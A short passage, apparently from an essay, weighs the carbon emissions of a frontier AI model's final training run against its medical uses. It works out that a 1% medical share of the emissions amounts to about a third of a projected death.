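A frontier laboratory could claim the same justification because clinics use its model. At Lan and colleagues' rate, the 154,000 tonnes from one final run would cause about 35 deaths by 2100. If medicine accounts for 1% of the model's use, its share is 1,540 tonnes, or about a third of a death. Saving one patient would outweigh that share, but the laboratory would have to justify the other 99% of the emissions separately.
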